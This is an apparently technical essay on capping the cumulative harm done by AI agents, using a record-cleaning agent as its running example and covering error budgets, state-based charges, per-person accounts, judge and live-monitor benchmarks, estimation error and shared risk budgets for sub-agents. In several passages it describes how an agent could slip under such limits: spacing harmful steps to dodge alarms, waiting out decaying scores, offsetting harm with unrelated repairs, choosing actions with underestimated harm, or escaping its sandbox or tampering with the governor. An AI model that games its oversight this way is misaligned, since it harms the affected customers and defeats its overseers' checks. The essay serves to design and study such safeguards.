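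The same proposal is relevant to whether people should use up a limit. The ICRP holds that dose limits alone don't protect workers enough, and that an employer must also justify the exposure and reduce it where that is reasonable. The American proposal would drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and let employers argue that further protection costs too much. According to AIP, the proposal gives $5,200 per rem of dose avoided per person as an example of a reasonable cost. That puts a price on harm below the cap, and the company could do the same for its record-cleaning agent.

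### Error budgets in software operations

The closest existing practice to a rolling limit on an AI agent may be the error budget, which software teams use to decide when to stop changing a running service. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a version from Google. If the target is to answer 99.9% of requests successfully, the budget is the other 0.1%, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks can fail 1,000 of them without exceeding the budget.

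When errors over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults. Releases resume when the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review, even if the total is still within the budget.

The service keeps running during the halt and can keep failing, so errors can still reach 1,000. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so stopping changes removes the most common cause. For the record-cleaning agent, the equivalent would be to suspend the fast method and let the slow one continue. The policy stops counting a failed request after four weeks, which is reasonable for the online game in Thurgood's example because a player can usually try again.

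Some teams use calendar months instead of a sliding window. Ewerlof notes in *SLO Compliance Period* that a team then gets its full budget back on the first of the month, even if it had a massive incident the day before.

Teams can also react before the budget is gone. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* covers ways to alert engineers in time, and Real Python's *error budget* describes a common measure called the burn rate, the speed at which a service uses its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the window. The fast method does 0.8 points of harm per step against a long-run allowance of 0.2, so its burn rate is 4.

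Suppose the company sets an alarm for more than 4 points of harm in any 10 steps, which is a burn rate above 2. An agent that uses only the fast method triggers it at step 6, after 4.8 points. An agent that spreads its fast steps evenly, about one in seven, takes at most two of them in any 10 steps. It causes at most 2.4 points of harm in that window, so it never triggers the alarm.

### Rolling limits for AI agents

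Published examples of rolling harm limits for AI agents seem to be scarce. Recent proposals mostly use allowances that run down as the agent acts, like the budget of Pan and colleagues. Mohammadi's *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a cumulative account of possible losses for each client, covering all the agents working for that client. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) borrows from insurance. Its software prices each action before it happens and allows it only if the price fits within the remaining capital.

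This preference is reasonable because Mohammadi's account and *Insuring Every Action* both concern actions that the agent can't simply undo, such as moving money or deleting data. If the money is still gone after a hundred steps, there is little reason to restore the allowance.

Constrained reinforcement learning has a standard limit for tasks without an end, which caps the long-run average harm per step. This limit is looser than any of the four rolling designs. A finite burst of harm doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps, so an agent could do 10,000 points of harm today and still stay within a long-run average limit of 0.2.

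If a risk score fades by a constant factor, an adversary can get around the limit by waiting for the score to fall. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves this, and also proves that the necessary wait doesn't grow with the length of the job.

A company can close part of the gap by adding a limit on total harm, counted in points that never expire. The record-cleaning agent might be limited to 20 points in any 100 steps and 2,000 points overall. When it reaches the overall limit, it stops until people have reviewed its work. This happens after about 10,000 steps at the highest permitted rate, or 20,000 if the agent uses only the slow method. The lifetime total is bounded only if reviewers are sometimes willing to refuse the agent another 2,000 points.

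## What changes when the outcome is judged as a whole instead of step by step?

The limits so far charge each step for its own harm and add up the charges. Aggregate accounting starts from the outcome. The company chooses a function Φ that scores how bad the state of the world is, in harm points, and charges each step for the change it makes:

cₜ = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state just before step t. Over n steps, numbered from 0, the charges add up to

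[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The changes in Φ at each step form a telescoping sum. The value of Φ at each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is Φ(end) − Φ(start), however many tool calls the agent makes.

Judging the outcome as a whole fixes two of the earlier scoring problems. Two steps that lock the same customer out for the same hour now score 1 point in total instead of 2. In the leaked-credentials case, reading the document scores zero and sending the email scores the full harm of the leak. The order of the steps still determines which one is assigned the harm, so the scores are a poor guide to which step was at fault.

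Reinforcement learning has used the same cancellation since at least 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell applied it to reward shaping, which gives an agent extra reward as a hint that it is making progress. The extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ here scores how promising a state is, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, no policy can collect more of this reward by cycling through the same states. The term for the final state, γⁿΦ(sₙ), can still change which policy is best, according to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023). A standard fix is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode can end, but a harm limit has to keep the final term because that term is the harm being limited.

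It also must not discount later harm, because a discount factor of 0.99 per step would shrink 800 points of harm at the end of a 1,000-step job to 0.03 points.

### The price of telescoping

A step that improves the state gets a negative charge, which breaks the condition that made the step-by-step budget check exact. Suppose a bad merge locks out 300 customers and the agent restores their access two hours later. If Φ is the number of customers currently locked out, it goes from 0 to 300 and back to 0, so the total charge is zero. But the customers have lost 600 hours of access in total, three times the budget. Many tests of agents that operate computers have a similar gap. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) criticises them for scoring the final state without considering how the agent got there, even when a run takes hundreds of steps.

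The company could also cap the total at every step by requiring Φ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀) ≤ 200. That would block the merge, but the agent could still lock out 150 customers, restore them, lock out another 150, and so on.

Another option is to count increases in Φ and ignore decreases. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) is similarly penalized only for effects that make things worse. When a run returns to its starting state, the increases and decreases are equal, so each is half of the total movement, as *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) proves for reward shaping. Under this rule, the bad merge would add 300 points to the harm total despite the repair. But the harm total still depends on how the agent divides its work. If a single call runs a script that merges the records, waits two hours and restores access,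 Φ is the same before and after the call, so no harm is counted.

The better fix is to change what Φ counts. If Φ is the number of customer-hours lost so far, it climbs to 600 while the customers wait and stays there after the agent restores their access. This Φ never falls, so no charge is negative, the charges still telescope, and the software can check the remaining budget as before. In general, telescoping charges can all be nonnegative only if Φ never falls. The agent still has a reason to repair its mistakes, because a repair stops the total from climbing. But somebody has to keep a record of past harm, since a copy of the finished database doesn't show who was locked out earlier.

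### Should later good pay for earlier harm?

The case for crediting a later act is strongest when that act prevents the harm. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. Some methods penalize the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the agent has no reason to close it.

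*Can we offset immorality?* (2016) distinguishes preventing a harm from compensating for it. Someone who takes a housemate's yoghurt but replaces it before the housemate gets home has prevented the harm, whereas someone who breaks a promise to come to a game and later pays for dinner has only compensated for it. Counting lost hours follows this distinction, because a repair reduces the count only by the hours it saves.

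In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) considers a machine that shocks a person harder the more weight there is on a scale. Adding one weight seems permissible if you also remove one at least as heavy. One simple explanation is that you have then done the person no harm. This explanation works only if both weights affect the same person.

Credit can also reward an agent for undoing its own work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the agent is also penalised for making the world different from how it would have been had it not acted, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A record-cleaning agent would have the same incentive to restore the duplicates it had removed if Φ counted every changed record as harm.

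*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent gains by avoiding shutdown, that the continuing reward could outweigh new side effects, and that many tasks have no single moment of completion. In 2021, they regarded offsetting as an unsolved problem. A company that counts only harm in Φ avoids the vase problem, provided it doesn't count the task's intended results as harm.

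The case against letting good outcomes offset harm is strongest when different people gain and lose. Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) discusses whether someone may smash one person's property and give another person the money to buy some. It quotes a reply that accepting such deals would undermine the norms that stop people from doing harm. Carbon offsets raise the same question. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* reports Stefánsson's argument that offsets at best reduce risks to people other than those the emissions endanger, so the money would do more good at an effective charity.

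Barry and Cullity think the type of offset matters. They hold that removing carbon from the air often makes the original emission permissible, while preventing somebody else's emission typically does not, according to *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, which is sceptical of their view. The equivalent distinction for the agent would be between restoring the accounts it broke and preventing lockouts it did not cause. A 2022 talk in the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* defended a more permissive view, that a person's other conduct can sometimes make a harmful act permissible.

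An agent under a harm budget can exploit credit in a way that is plainly unacceptable. Suppose 500 customers were locked out before the job began, and Φ again counts everyone currently locked out. The agent restores access for all 500, then uses a careless method that locks out 700 others. Its total is 700 − 500 = 200 points, which is exactly the budget.

### One account or many

The company can prevent this by giving each customer a separate account. Let Φᵢ be the harm to customer i. The total is then

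Σ max{0, Φᵢ(end) − Φᵢ(start)}

with one term for each customer. The agent gets credit for undoing harm to a customer, but can't transfer that credit to anyone else. In the example above, the total is 700 points instead of 200. Each account still telescopes, so splitting the work into smaller calls changes nothing. The zero works as it does in the harm formula of Richens and colleagues.

The moral argument for separate accounts is that, as Steuwer puts it in *One by one*, "You and I lead different lives." A customer who loses an hour gets nothing from the hour a stranger gains. Separate accounts also let the company cap the harm to each person, as the dose limits in ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* do for radiation. The company still needs a cap on the total, because the agent could harm many customers a little without exceeding any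 personal cap.

Accounts can also separate kinds of harm. Courts do something similar when they decide whether a benefit should reduce the damages a wrongdoer owes. *Offsetting Benefits* describes one rule, which is to subtract the benefit only if it affects the same "interest" as the harm. The paper also says that the law in this area is widely considered a mess. In one hard case, a driver causes an accident while rushing an injured person to hospital, so the benefit goes to a third party.

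With separate budgets for lockouts and leaked addresses, the company doesn't have to decide in advance how many hours of lockout are as bad as a leak. The budgets still imply an answer, which depends on how much more work the agent could do if each budget were slightly larger. Suppose that one more hour of lockout would let the agent clean 10 more records, and one more leak would let it clean 500. The company is then treating a leak as equivalent to 50 hours of lockout. If it thinks a leak is worse than that, it should allow fewer leaks and more lockouts. Separate budgets also stop the agent when one budget is used up and the others are barely touched, even if allowing slightly more of one harm and less of another would be better for every customer.

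### Do trivial harms belong in the sum?

Suppose the agent runs a heavy database query that delays 720,000 customers by one second each. The delays add up to 200 customer-hours, which uses the whole budget, although perhaps nobody noticed them.

The argument for counting the delays is that people suffer their sum, and the customers did wait 720,000 seconds in total. If the software ignores each delay because it is small, then, as with a per-action threshold, the agent can run the query 3,600 times and make every customer wait an hour while the recorded harm stays at zero.

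The International Commission on Radiological Protection gives the best-known warning against such sums. Suppose 100 million people each receive 0.01 millisieverts. Their collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts, which works out to 50 cancer deaths at the commission's risk figure of about 5% per sievert. In its 2007 recommendations, the commission advises against calculating cancer deaths from trivial individual doses in this way and says it is inappropriate to add up very low doses over long periods.

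The commission assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at small doses, so it adds together doses from different sources. It also keeps collective dose as a way to compare technologies and protective measures, a use that ICRP (2021) endorsed again. On this view, a sum of tiny harms can help someone choose between two ways of doing a job, but it shouldn't be used to predict how many people will be hurt.

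For an agent's harms, the answer depends partly on whether anybody has measured harms that small. The company can read one-second delays from its logs, but it may only be guessing at the chance that a slightly exposed address leads to fraud. If it guesses one in a million, it would expect ten victims among ten million exposed customers, but the true figure could be one or a hundred if the guess is off by a factor of ten.

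It also matters whether the harm is proportional to the length of the delay. If customers give up on logging in after a minute's delay but never after a second's, 3,600 one-second delays spread over different people do less harm than one hour-long delay. The company could check this by comparing how many customers give up after delays of different lengths.

Small harms to the same person should be added together before anyone decides that they are trivial. Any cutoff then applies to the customer's total rather than to each step, much like the global cutoff that Stefánsson and Lundgren contrasted with a local one. The result also depends on how much the company counts once a total passes the cutoff. Suppose it ignores totals of up to a minute and counts larger ones in full. The first 60 queries then add nothing to the counted harm, and the 61st adds 12,200 hours. If the company counts only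 the time beyond the first minute, the 61st query adds 200 hours, as does every later one.

### How well can judges assess a whole run?

When a company can't detect a harm from its own database, a language model usually judges the run by reading its record after it finishes. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 1,000 synthetic runs, which averaged nine turns and included 497 unsafe runs. In some runs, a risk planted early took effect only several turns later. The best judge, GPT-5.4, caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, and 68.5% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. Together these give an F1 score of 76.7%, which is modest because calling every run unsafe would score about 66%. GPT-5.4 also identified the source of the risk in only 33.6% of unsafe runs.

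Specialised safety models do no better on average. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), three of them had average scores between 40.8% and 61.1% across six collections of runs, on a version of F1 that weights safe and unsafe runs equally. A detector that reads a language model's internal activity reached 62.6%.

Judging a whole run can be more accurate than judging each step. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared both approaches with human verdicts on 128 runs by a phone-using agent. The whole-run judge agreed with people more closely than the step-by-step judge, which was too lenient. These verdicts concerned task success, and side effects seem harder to judge. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts labelled side effects separately from success, so an agent that buys the requested product along with several irrelevant ones can succeed and still be labelled as having caused side effects. *To Jev or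 Not to Jev* (2026) tested language-model judges on 292 of these runs, and their F1 scores for side effects were only 27% to 34%. Only 19 of the runs had side effects, so these scores are imprecise.

A judge can also inspect what the agent changed. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave one judge the record of the run and another read-only access to the files, accounts or web pages the agent left behind. Both used the same model and the same definition of harm. These are the shares of confirmed harms they caught:

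| Type of task | Judge reads the record | Judge inspects the world | At least one of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File system (44 harms) | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Web browser (22 harms) | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| General computer use (61 harms) | 67% | 64% | 77% |
| All (127 harms) | 60% | 78% | 86% |

The judge that inspected the world raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless computer-use runs, compared with 6 for the other judge. A single judge given both kinds of evidence did worse than two separate judges, apparently because it inspected less once it had the record.

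In one case, the judge inspecting the world missed a deletion because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. It had Φ(end) but not Φ(start), and a state-difference charge needs both. In eight of the ten cases that only the record revealed, the agent had done something harmful that left the world unchanged. The charge would miss these too, unless Φ included a record of what happened.

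Agents often do badly when judged by the outcome. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models on 716 software tasks and judged each finished run by its commands and the changes it left in the project. Even the best model had a harmful violation in more than 54% of cases, and none completed more than 31% of the tasks safely. The tasks contain traps, such as malicious instructions hidden in project files, so agents should do better on ordinary work.

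These benchmarks mostly check whether a run contains a violation and seldom measure how much harm it does. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, counts a run as unsafe if at least one action breaks a rule. By that standard, a run of 1,000 fast steps, each of them permitted, is safe.

### When the verdict comes too late

Judging a run after it ends can't prevent harm during it, so *PASTABench* tests language models as live monitors that decide after each turn whether to stop the agent. A stop is "perfect" if it comes after the first sign of risk but before irreversible harm, and if the monitor also correctly identifies which of 13 kinds of risk is involved. GPT-4o did best of the 16 models, with 40.74% perfect stops, and the average was 28.22%. Newer models may do better.

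Most timing errors were early stops. On average, monitors stopped 46.61% of runs before the first sign of risk and only 0.44% too late, although it is unclear whether the second figure includes runs they never stopped. One monitor interrupted an agent that was heating cooking oil normally, three turns before the real danger. Some models seem to react to alarming words. When the researchers replaced words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's early stops moved into the right period, compared with only 27 of QwQ-32B's, although the two models had originally stopped early about as often. The benchmark can't measure how often monitors would interrupt safe work, because every run in it contains a hazard.

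*SafetyDrift* tries to predict violations. It tracks what data the agent has seen, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible, then calculates the probability that the run will end in a violation.

Judging a run after it ends can still help prevent harm in later runs. Setia and colleagues suggest running their judge once on a wide range of tasks, then turning the harms it finds into cheap automatic checks. They don't propose it as a live monitor, because it is expensive and its verdicts vary.

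For the record-cleaning job, the company can judge the outcome before any customer is affected. The agent works on a copy of the database, and the software lists the differences between the copy and the original. The judges in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) use such lists, though mainly to decide whether an agent has completed its task. The company estimates how many customers the changes would lock out and for how long, and applies the changes only if the total is acceptable. This works as long as the agent's actions stay inside the copy. An email or a payment takes effect at once, so the software has to judge it beforehand.

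## How accurate is the running total, and can several agents share it?

All of these limits rely on estimates of harm. If the estimates are too low, an agent can do far more harm than the company agreed to while its recorded total stays within budget. The total's accuracy depends on the kind of error, because over a thousand steps some errors cancel out and others accumulate.

### How errors add up

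Suppose the software rounds the harm from each step to the nearest whole point. A slow step does 0.1 points of harm, which rounds to zero, so an episode of 1,000 slow steps does 100 points of harm and the software records none of it. A fast step does 0.8 points, which rounds up to 1. An agent that plans with the rounded figures takes 200 fast steps, which seem to use the whole 200-point budget, and 800 slow steps, which seem to do no harm. Its real total is 160 + 80 = 240 points.

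Rounding each step's points up to a whole number would keep the real total below 200, but the agent would have to stop after 200 steps with either method. Keeping the decimals is better. If the software can store only whole numbers, it can record 1 point for a slow step with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The expected total is then correct, and the recorded total over 1,000 slow steps has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points.

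A bias is an error in the same direction at every step, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the software records 0.05 points too little each time, it misses 50 points over 1,000 steps, and an agent that uses up its recorded budget of 200 in those steps really does 250 points of harm. Random errors partly cancel. If the errors at each step are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their sum over n steps has a standard deviation of σ√n. With σ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, that is about 1.6 points.

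Errors often have a common cause, such as a model that misjudges a whole class of records. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of any two steps makes the total much less reliable:

| Steps | Bias of 0.05 a step | Independent noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.05 with correlation 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 158 |

The company can allow for independent noise by holding back about 3 points of the budget. To find a bias, it has to check what really happened after a sample of steps, and the sample may need to be very large. Suppose nine fast steps in ten lock nobody out and the tenth locks one customer out for eight hours. The average is then 0.8 points per step, and the company would have to follow up roughly 9,000 fast steps to measure it to within 0.05.

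### How well do language models estimate harm?

The company can count lockouts, but a language model has to estimate the harm from many tool calls. Recent evidence suggests that models are good at ranking harms. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for embodied agents such as robots, two models independently rated the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. Their rankings correlated at 0.94. People agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs, though each pair came from two different severity levels, which made the comparison easier.

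A harm budget requires ratings that show how much more harmful one action is than another, as well as which is worse. Suppose a model rates the slow method 1 and the fast method 2. The order is right, but a fast step does eight times as much harm as a slow one. If the company scales the ratings so that a slow step counts as its true 0.1 points, a fast step counts as 0.2 instead of 0.8. The agent can then use the fast method for all 1,000 steps without exceeding the budget of 200, even though it does 800 points of harm.

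There is little direct evidence on how large the errors in harm estimates are. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested whether language models could predict how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks. When predictions of similar size were grouped, the groups differed from the real success rates by an average of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Single predictions can be further off, because errors within a group partly cancel. The models also had results from comparable agents, and a company rarely has such data for the harm of a tool call. Even errors of that size would add up over a long job. If a model puts the chance of a leak 2 percentage points too low at every step, 1,000 steps will on average contain 20 more leaks than it predicts.

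Adjusting risk scores after comparing them with outcomes can make them more accurate. In *NEXUS* (2026), this recalibration cut the error in a risk scorer's probabilities by a factor of about 6.5. The scorer was a simple statistical model that rated whole plans from a synthetic benchmark, so a language model that rates single actions might improve by more or less.

Models also miss some harms entirely, which has the same effect as rounding them to zero. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, gave models 328 risky runs of simulated tool use. The models recognised over 98% of the risks from a short abstract description, but only 60.3% to 88.4% from the record of the run. When one model summarised the situation before another judged the proposed action, the share of runs graded fully safe rose from 9.1% to 72.3% with GPT-4o. The models date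 from 2023 to early 2025. Every run was risky, so the recognition tests can't measure false alarms.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a newer, deployed model that checks actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they take effect. The model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Software that scores only the damage might avoid some of these mistakes.

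Asking people to check every step is unlikely to be more accurate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the testers weren't working on their own projects.

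For a separate analysis, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in flagged sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The grades can help sort incidents, but a budget shouldn't simply add them up, because the scale doesn't imply that ten harms of grade 1 are as bad as one of grade 10.

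### When each charge depends on what came before

The record-cleaning agent chooses each step after seeing the results of earlier ones, and it may stop early. This is adaptive spending, meaning that the size and number of the charges depend on what has already happened. Adding up the charges is still correct if each one is the exact harm done, but if they are only bounds on a random loss, we need to prove that the sum is a valid bound on the total.

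The clearest formal treatment comes from differential privacy, where each release of data uses up part of a privacy budget ε. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, defined two tools:

- A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget and decides before each release whether to continue. With high probability, it halts before the privacy loss exceeds the budget.
- A privacy odometer needs no budget. It reports an upper bound on the loss so far, and with high probability this bound holds whenever the analyst stops.

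The remaining-budget check on an agent works like a filter, and its running total of harm works like an odometer.

Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition is valid for both, even if an analyst picks each ε after seeing all earlier results. But addition can greatly overstate the loss, because the privacy losses of separate releases partly cancel, as random errors do. For 1,000 releases, each with ε = 0.01, addition gives a total of 10. A tighter formula, advanced composition, gives about 1.8, with a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

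The sharper formula assumes that the analyst fixes every ε in advance. Otherwise it can fail, because the analyst may stop at an unlucky moment. In the record-cleaning example with independent noise, there is a 5% chance that the recorded total is more than 2.6 points too low after 1,000 steps, but a nearly 10% chance that it is that far off at some point during those steps.

An odometer has to be right at all of those points, so it needs a wider margin. Rogers and colleagues proved that some widening is unavoidable, though small. A filter can match the sharper formula up to a constant factor, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) later removed that factor. However, *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter using exact accounting, which is more precise still, can let the loss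 exceed its budget under adaptive spending, though the excess is limited for the most widely used kind of budget.

For a harm budget, simple addition is the right rule. Harm costs are never negative, so they can't cancel as privacy losses do.

Accuracy also depends on what information the software can use. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, construct a case in which an odometer's error grows with the square root of the number of releases if it uses only the record of which release methods ran. If it also uses the actual outputs, its expected error stays bounded. Similarly, software that reads only the agent's tool calls has to count possible lockouts against the budget. Checking the login system as well lets it count only the lockouts that happened.

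### Several agents, one budget

Suppose the record-cleaning agent divides its job among four sub-agents, with 250 steps each. If each one starts with a copy of the 200-point budget, each can use the fast method throughout and do exactly 200 points of harm, for a total of 800.

If each sub-agent instead gets 50 points, it can take 35 fast steps and 215 slow ones. The four clean 2,980 records, only 14 fewer than a single agent with the whole budget. Equal shares work less well when the parts of the job differ. Splitting the points 300 and 100 between databases A and B from the earlier example cleans more records than giving each 200.

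A single shared account lets the sub-agents draw points where they are useful, but simultaneous requests can overdraw it. If two sub-agents check a balance of 1 point at the same moment, both may get permission for a fast step and together use 1.6 points. The software therefore has to check the balance and subtract the charge in one operation.

Delegation can also make the harm estimates less accurate. Anthropic explains that, inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's request normally would, so any task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs its check when the main agent hands out work, and checks the sub-agent's full history of actions when the sub-agent returns.

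### Charging for authority instead of for every sub-agent

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, a method in which an agent shares one budget with the sub-agents it creates and any that they create in turn. The budget, δ, is the highest acceptable probability that the group causes a catastrophe during the episode. The system's operator defines what counts as a catastrophe.

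New sub-agents start in a sandbox, where outside controls make the catastrophe impossible. They use computing time but none of the risk budget. When a sub-agent requests an action or permission that could cause the catastrophe, a central program called the governor estimates the risk, then either refuses the request or deducts the risk from the shared budget and grants the request in one operation. A retry uses more of the budget, and a request that a person has approved still has to go through the governor. In the record-cleaning job, editing a copy of the database would use none of the risk budget, but applying the edits to the real one would use some.

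Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved request causes a catastrophe, aᵢ the charge for it, and Fᵢ₋₁ everything the governor could observe before approving it, including whatever led the agents to select that request. The theorem has two conditions:

P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) ≤ aᵢ for every i, and Σ aᵢ ≤ δ in every episode

If both hold, the probability of any catastrophe is at most δ. The proof starts from the fact that the chance of at least one event can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Each separate chance is the average of P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) over all possible histories, so

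P(H₁ or … or Hₙ) ≤ Σ P(Hᵢ) = Σ E[P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁)] ≤ E[Σ aᵢ] ≤ δ

This is true for every n, so it also covers a sequence of requests with no fixed end. The sub-agents' failures don't have to be independent, and the number of sub-agents can depend on what earlier ones found. Wang discloses using OpenAI's Codex to help develop the proofs, but this one is short enough to check by hand.

The same argument works for harm points. If each charge is at least the step's expected harm, given everything known before the step, and the charges never add up to more than 200, then the expected total harm is at most 200, although the actual harm in a single episode can still be higher.

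The governor doesn't have to keep the whole balance in one place. An agent v with a balance of Bᵥ can pass some of it on, provided that

sᵥ + Σ Bᵤ ≤ Bᵥ

where sᵥ is what it spends itself and Bᵤ is what it gives to sub-agent u. An agent with a 5% budget could spend 1% and give two sub-agents 2% each, but it couldn't give them 5% each. Because no balance is ever copied, the total spent stays within δ however many layers of sub-agents there are.

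Wang also shows how to find a price for risk when the types of agent and their average results are known in advance. This price works like the harm price. Each agent can compare the value of authorising one more sub-agent with the price of the extra risk, without knowing what the other agents are doing. The price controls only average budget use over many episodes, so the governor still has to enforce the budget in each one.

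The alternative is to charge for every sub-agent when it is created, with no refund if it never receives authority. Any plan that fits the budget under that rule also fits under Progressive Risk Vesting, which charges only for the sub-agents that receive authority. Wang simulated 200,000 episodes in which a parent agent created several candidate solutions, scored them with some error and activated the one with the best score. The risk budget was 5% and each charge was 1%.

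Charging at creation allowed at most five candidates. When charges applied only at activation, the best number of candidates was 14, and average usefulness after computing costs rose 5.75%, from 0.697 to 0.737. The simulation assumed every charge was valid and didn't test whether real agents would be safe.

### Estimates that are right only on average

The condition on P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) is hard to meet because agents choose which requests to make. Suppose half of the possible requests are harmless and half have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that can't tell them apart assigns 1% to each, which is correct on average. But if the parent agent forwards the difficult cases, and those are the risky half, each approved request has a 2% risk, twice the reported risk. With a 5% budget, the governor would approve five such requests at 1% each, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about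 9.6%.

Random errors that would otherwise average out can also become a bias when the agent chooses actions by their estimated harm. Suppose the record-cleaning agent can pick from ten batches of records at each step, all with a true harm of 0.8 points, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it always picks the batch with the lowest estimate, that estimate is about 0.077 points too low on average. After 1,000 steps, the running total is about 77 points too low.

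Wang warns that a monitor's score doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition by itself. The theorem assumes valid charges and doesn't explain how to obtain them. About 300 test trials without a catastrophe would support a charge of 1% with 95% confidence, but only if agents had selected the requests as they do in real use. A change in the work or a deliberate attack could invalidate the result. The guarantee also fails if an agent can escape the sandbox or tamper with the governor.

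### When authority spreads

To study how risk grows without a budget, Wang uses a simple model in which every agent with authority can pass authority on. Each such agent creates m candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability s. The average number of new agents with authority is therefore

R = m × s

Each agent with authority also has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. Let h be the probability that none ever happens. The first agent must do no harm, and neither may any of its authorised sub-agents or their descendants. If the number of candidates follows a Poisson distribution, this gives

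h = (1 − p) × e^(−R(1 − h))

and the largest solution between 0 and 1 is the correct one. Total risk behaves very differently depending on whether R is below, equal to or above 1:

| R | Chance of a catastrophe when p is 0.5% | What happens as p becomes very small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.23% | Falls in proportion to p, to about 2.5p |
| 1 | 9.68% | Falls in proportion to the square root of p |
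| 1.4 | 51.86% | Never falls below 51.10% |

At R = 0.6, authority reaches an average of 2.5 agents before dying out, so making each agent twice as safe roughly halves the total risk. At R = 1, the same change reduces the risk by only about 30%. At R = 1.4, authority has a 51.10% chance of spreading forever, in which case some agent eventually fails. A system can still search widely while keeping R below 1. For example, if each agent with authority creates three candidates, R stays below 1 as long as fewer than a third of them receive authority.

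The 51.10% floor is an idealisation because real jobs end. Wang presents the model as a diagnostic and says that the synthetic studies don't estimate the safety of deployed agents. The shared budget doesn't depend on R, because a 5% budget charged 1% per approval allows only five approvals, however fast authority would otherwise spread.

The model also treats failures as independent, although sub-agents often run on the same language model and use the same tools. If there is a 1% chance that they share a defect that is certain to cause a catastrophe, the total risk is at least 1%, however small p is. The theorem still holds, but the governor has to add at least 1% to the running total for the first approval, and at least another 1% for each further request it approves before the result of the first is known.

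## What happens to each limit when harms compound?

Charges can add up to the wrong total even if each one is exact. Adding them assumes that each step does a fixed amount of harm, regardless of what the agent did before or what happens afterwards. Compounding harm breaks this assumption because either its size depends on the harm already accumulated, or it grows until somebody repairs it.

### Ten backup copies

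Suppose the company keeps ten identical copies of its order archive, and the agent deletes one copy per step to free disk space. Customers lose nothing until the tenth deletion, which destroys the archive and does 10,000 points of harm.

The company could measure each deletion by comparing ten copies with nine. Nobody is worse off with nine, so each deletion scores zero, and the total is zero. Measuring the deletions after all ten have happened overstates the harm instead of understating it. Without the fourth deletion, for instance, one copy would have survived, so that deletion scores 10,000 points. The same is true of the other nine, so the total is 100,000.

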